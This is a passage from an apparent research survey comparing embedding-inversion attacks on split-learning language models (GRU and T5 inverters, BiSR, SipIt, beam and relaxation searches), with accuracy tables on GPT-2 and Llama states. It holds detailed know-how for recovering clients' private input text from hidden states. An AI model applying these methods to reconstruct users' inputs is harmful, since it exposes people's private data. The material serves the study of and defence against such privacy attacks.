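| MAEM | Qwen3.6-27B, 42 | One | Web text, up to 512 tokens | Web text | Copy of the target, 27B | Full model | Centred cosine 0.76 |

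The two BiSR rows differ only in the matching step, so matching the states adds about nine points in Chen and colleagues' results. The two T5 rows use the same trained inverter, so the 31-point drop that Dong and colleagues found must come from the text. The second set of prompts is both longer and less like the training text, and we can't tell from the scores how much each difference contributed to the drop.

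The T5 inverter scored 96.9 and the GRU 85.0, but the T5 inverter trained on the same collection of text that it was scored on, and the GRU mostly did not. The gap may therefore not come from the T5 inverter's larger pretrained decoder. When the GRU's training text matched, it scored between 94 and 96 on code, maths problems and everyday questions. The choice of measure also favours the T5 inverter, which was scored with token F1, while the GRU was scored with ROUGE-L. If both measures count the same tokens, ROUGE-L can't exceed token F1, because every token in the longest common sequence is also a shared token. Depth favours the GRU, because a token is usually harder to recover from its state at layer 16, which the T5 inverter reads, than at layer 6, which the GRU reads. With the training text matched, the gap between the published scores is small, and it could disappear or grow if both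 inverters read the same layer.

Rep2Text's 48% is not evidence of a weak decoder, because it had to recover 16 tokens from a single state. Qu and colleagues' constrained search on Llama-65B scored lower than the beam search on GPT-2, but it inverted states from 60 layers deep in a model about 500 times larger. The same search reached 92.75% accuracy on Llama2-70B. The MAEM's cosine similarity can't be converted into a share of recovered words.

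### How much the setting alone can change a score

Politis and Pappas ran one inverter, a ridge regression followed by a nearest-token lookup, on GPT-2's layer 6 states for several kinds of text. It recovered 63% of tokens in Wikipedia passages, 65% in Python code and 100% in synthetic clinical notes. The notes came from templates, so real clinical records would probably be harder to recover.

The scores on Wikipedia and code are similar, but the code tokens are much easier to guess. An attacker who always guesses the most common token gets 20% of the code tokens right, but only 2.6% of the Wikipedia tokens. Without this baseline, a high score on repetitive text can look like good inversion.

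The same inverter recovered a larger share of tokens from longer passages. On Wikipedia, the share rose from 82.5% for 64-token passages to 90.2% for 128-token passages, and on code it rose from 79.7% to 86.7%. The T5 inverter, by contrast, had trouble with long prompts. A per-position inverter can't skip or repeat positions, and longer calibration passages probably gave the regression more tokens to learn from. So a comparison between per-position and whole-sequence decoding could favour either one, depending on the text length.

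Layer depth can have an even larger effect. In another experiment on GPT-2, Politis and Pappas compressed each hidden state from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256, then searched for input vectors that reproduced the compressed state. With a fixed linear compression, the search recovered 67% of tokens after layer 2, 51% after layer 6 and 19% after layer 11. The text and the number of search steps were the same for all three layers.

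### Five attacks on the same GPT-2 states

The best-controlled comparison in this literature tests five attacks on the same 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each. Politis and Pappas fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-2 and attacked each twice, with different random seeds. The attacker had either the public early layers or the client's fine-tuned ones. The table gives token accuracy.

| Layer | Attacker's copy | GRU alone | Refined BiSR | Ridge map and beam | SipIt, up to 128 steps | Beam with gradients |
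|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 91.90 | 96.16 | 97.39 | 97.45 | 98.29 |
| 3 | Client's own | 91.90 | 97.79 | 97.81 | 98.89 | 98.72 |
| 6 | Public | 91.67 | 93.21 | 94.20 | 95.25 | 97.38 |
| 6 | Client's own | 91.67 | 98.25 | 94.81 | 98.14 | 98.27 |

Refined BiSR and the last attack in the table also use the gradients that the server returns during training. The other three use only the hidden states.

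The GRU scores lowest in every row. Its accuracy doesn't depend on the attacker's copy because it always trains on states from the public layers and never checks its output. It loses only 0.2 points between layers 3 and 6, while the ridge map and beam search lose about 3 with either copy. An exact copy doesn't prevent that loss, so the likely cause is the ridge map's shortlist, which misses the right token more often at layer 6. SipIt, which has no shortlist, loses only 0.75 points with the client's own layers.

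None of the five attacks gives the GRU's best guesses to the beam search. That combination would directly test the shortlist, although the GRU also trains on more text than the ridge map.

The ranking of the other attacks depends on what the attacker knows. At layer 6 with the public copy, refined BiSR scores 4.17 points below the beam search with gradients (95% interval 3.53 to 4.79). It also scores below the beam search without gradients, which has less information. With the client's own layers, refined BiSR and the beam search with gradients differ by only 0.02 points, well within the uncertainty. BiSR's refinement can move to any input vector, so an exact copy helps it a lot, but an approximate copy can lead it to the wrong token.

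Gradients also matter less when the attacker has an exact copy of the client's layers. In that setting, SipIt uses only the hidden states and comes within 0.13 points of the best attack at layer 6.

Politis and Pappas gave the inverters the same text and hidden states but not the same amount of computation. Their version of BiSR trains its GRU for 20 epochs, then takes 32 steps to match the gradients and 800 to match the states. Each of these steps adjusts the whole text and needs gradients through the copied layers. The beam search makes about 2,000 checks per passage, each of which needs only a forward pass. SipIt takes up to 128 steps for each of the 32 tokens, or 4,096 in total. With exact layers and no step limit, it should recover every token, so the 1.9% it misses at layer 6 is probably due to the limit rather than the design.

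Exact match, the share of passages recovered without an error, varies more than token accuracy. It ranged from 1.7% to 58.6% across a wider set of attack settings on the same undefended layer-6 targets.

### Searches with and without a trained start

Gu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VFLAIR-LLM*, also ran several attacks on the same hidden states. VFLAIR-LLM is a software framework and benchmark for split learning, and it includes three ways to recover the input:

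- Vanilla model inversion is a gradient-based search from scratch, with one adjustable input vector per token.
- Relaxation-based inversion searches over blends of token embeddings instead of arbitrary vectors.
- BiSR runs the same kind of search as vanilla inversion, but starts from a trained inverter's guess.

In relaxation-based inversion, the input vector at position i is:

xᵢ = softmax(zᵢ / T) E

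Here E is the embedding table, and zᵢ has one adjustable number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax turns these numbers into weights that sum to 1. A lower temperature T concentrates the weight on fewer tokens, and the benchmark uses T = 0.5.

The benchmark covers seven tasks with BERT, GPT-2, Mistral-7B and CodeLlama-7B as target models. In its tests of inversion during inference, the client holds the first two or three layers, and the attacker has an exact copy of them. Most tasks use 100 test texts, and the results are averages over five random seeds. The measure is recall, the share of the original text that the attack recovers.

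Without a defence, BiSR and vanilla inversion both recover more than about 60% of the text on most tasks. Gu and colleagues report that vanilla and relaxation-based inversion do much worse on general instructions and maths problems than on short film reviews. They report no such drop for BiSR, which suggests BiSR's trained starting point helps most on harder text.

This is close to a controlled test of that starting point, because vanilla inversion and BiSR's second stage use the same number of optimisation rounds and learning rate on all but one dataset. But BiSR also had 100 texts to train on, or 300 for the general instructions, while the other two attacks had none. The benchmark also has no score for BiSR's trained inverter alone, so its results don't show how much the search contributes.

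Searching over blends also did poorly in two other studies. Chen and colleagues tested a version that first mapped the observed states back to the first layer with a small trained network. Its ROUGE-L averaged 67.7 on LLaMA2, 68.7 on GPT2-large and 28.2 on ChatGLM3, far below even the GRU alone, which averaged between 82 and 87. Their blend search compared states by Euclidean distance, while BiSR uses cosine similarity, which worked much better in BiSR's own search. Some of the gap could therefore come from the distance measure.

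When Dong and colleagues tried blends on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the recovered text had no tokens in common with the original, even when they attacked the first layer. They attribute this to the large vocabularies and depth of modern models, which make the search more likely to settle on a poor solution. For each token of a Llama 3 prompt, the search has to adjust about 128,000 weights for a blend, compared with 4,096 numbers for an input vector.

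The three studies use different target models and measures, so their scores shouldn't be compared directly. But each study compares attacks on its own hidden states, and in all three, blending does worse than the best alternative. That agreement is stronger evidence than any comparison of scores between the papers.

The size of the gap depends on the layer, however. When Chen and colleagues gave the client more of LLaMA2's layers, the blend search's score fell from over 60 to about 20, while the GRU's fell only slightly. Following the GRU with a search over input vectors still scored higher than the GRU alone, and that score also fell little. A benchmark that tests only the second or third layer, as VFLAIR-LLM does by default, may therefore understate the value of a trained inverter.

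Batch size had a similar effect in Chen and colleagues' tests on GPT2-large. Larger batches made the blend search less accurate but didn't affect the GRU's accuracy. The search has to recover all the texts in a batch together, while the GRU processes each one separately.

### Trained decoders against search in deeper layers

Two studies that compare trained text generators with search on much larger models reach different conclusions. On Llama-65B, Qu and colleagues' constrained search recovered almost four times as many tokens as the best earlier trained decoder. Dong and colleagues found their T5 inverter comparable to search on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

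Differences between the decoders may explain much of the disagreement, because the ones that Qu and colleagues tested lack the T5 inverter's constant access to the hidden states. The layers, target models and texts also differ, so the comparison doesn't show how well a T5 inverter would do on Llama-65B.

### Input vectors or cross-attention

None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of how the hidden states enter the decoder. The T5 inverter uses cross-attention and Rep2Text supplies input vectors, but the two systems also differ in decoder, training text and number of hidden states.

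The nearest evidence on cross-attention comes from Li and colleagues' question-answering test, in which a T5-base inverter did slightly better than a Llama-3.1-8B inverter when each was given one hidden state. Only the T5 has cross-attention, but the two models also differ greatly in size and pretraining. A single state is also a poor test of cross-attention, because the decoder doesn't have to find the right token's state among many.

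When there is one hidden state per token, supplying the states as input vectors could work better than cross-attention because of their order. Suppose a decoder-only model receives ten states as its first ten input vectors and then writes the ten tokens. It predicts token 1 from position 10, token 2 from position 11 and so on, so the state for the token it is predicting is always nine positions back. This distance depends on the text's length but is constant within a text. Llama's self-attention encodes the distance between positions, so the model could learn to attend to the states in order. T5's cross-attention has no such position information.

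A direct test would build two versions of one pretrained decoder, using the same hidden states and training text for both. One version would receive the states as input vectors and the other through new cross-attention layers. The test would have to include both frozen and fine-tuned decoders, because a frozen decoder has never learned to copy from hidden states. It would also need long texts with repeated phrases, where losing track of the position does the most damage.
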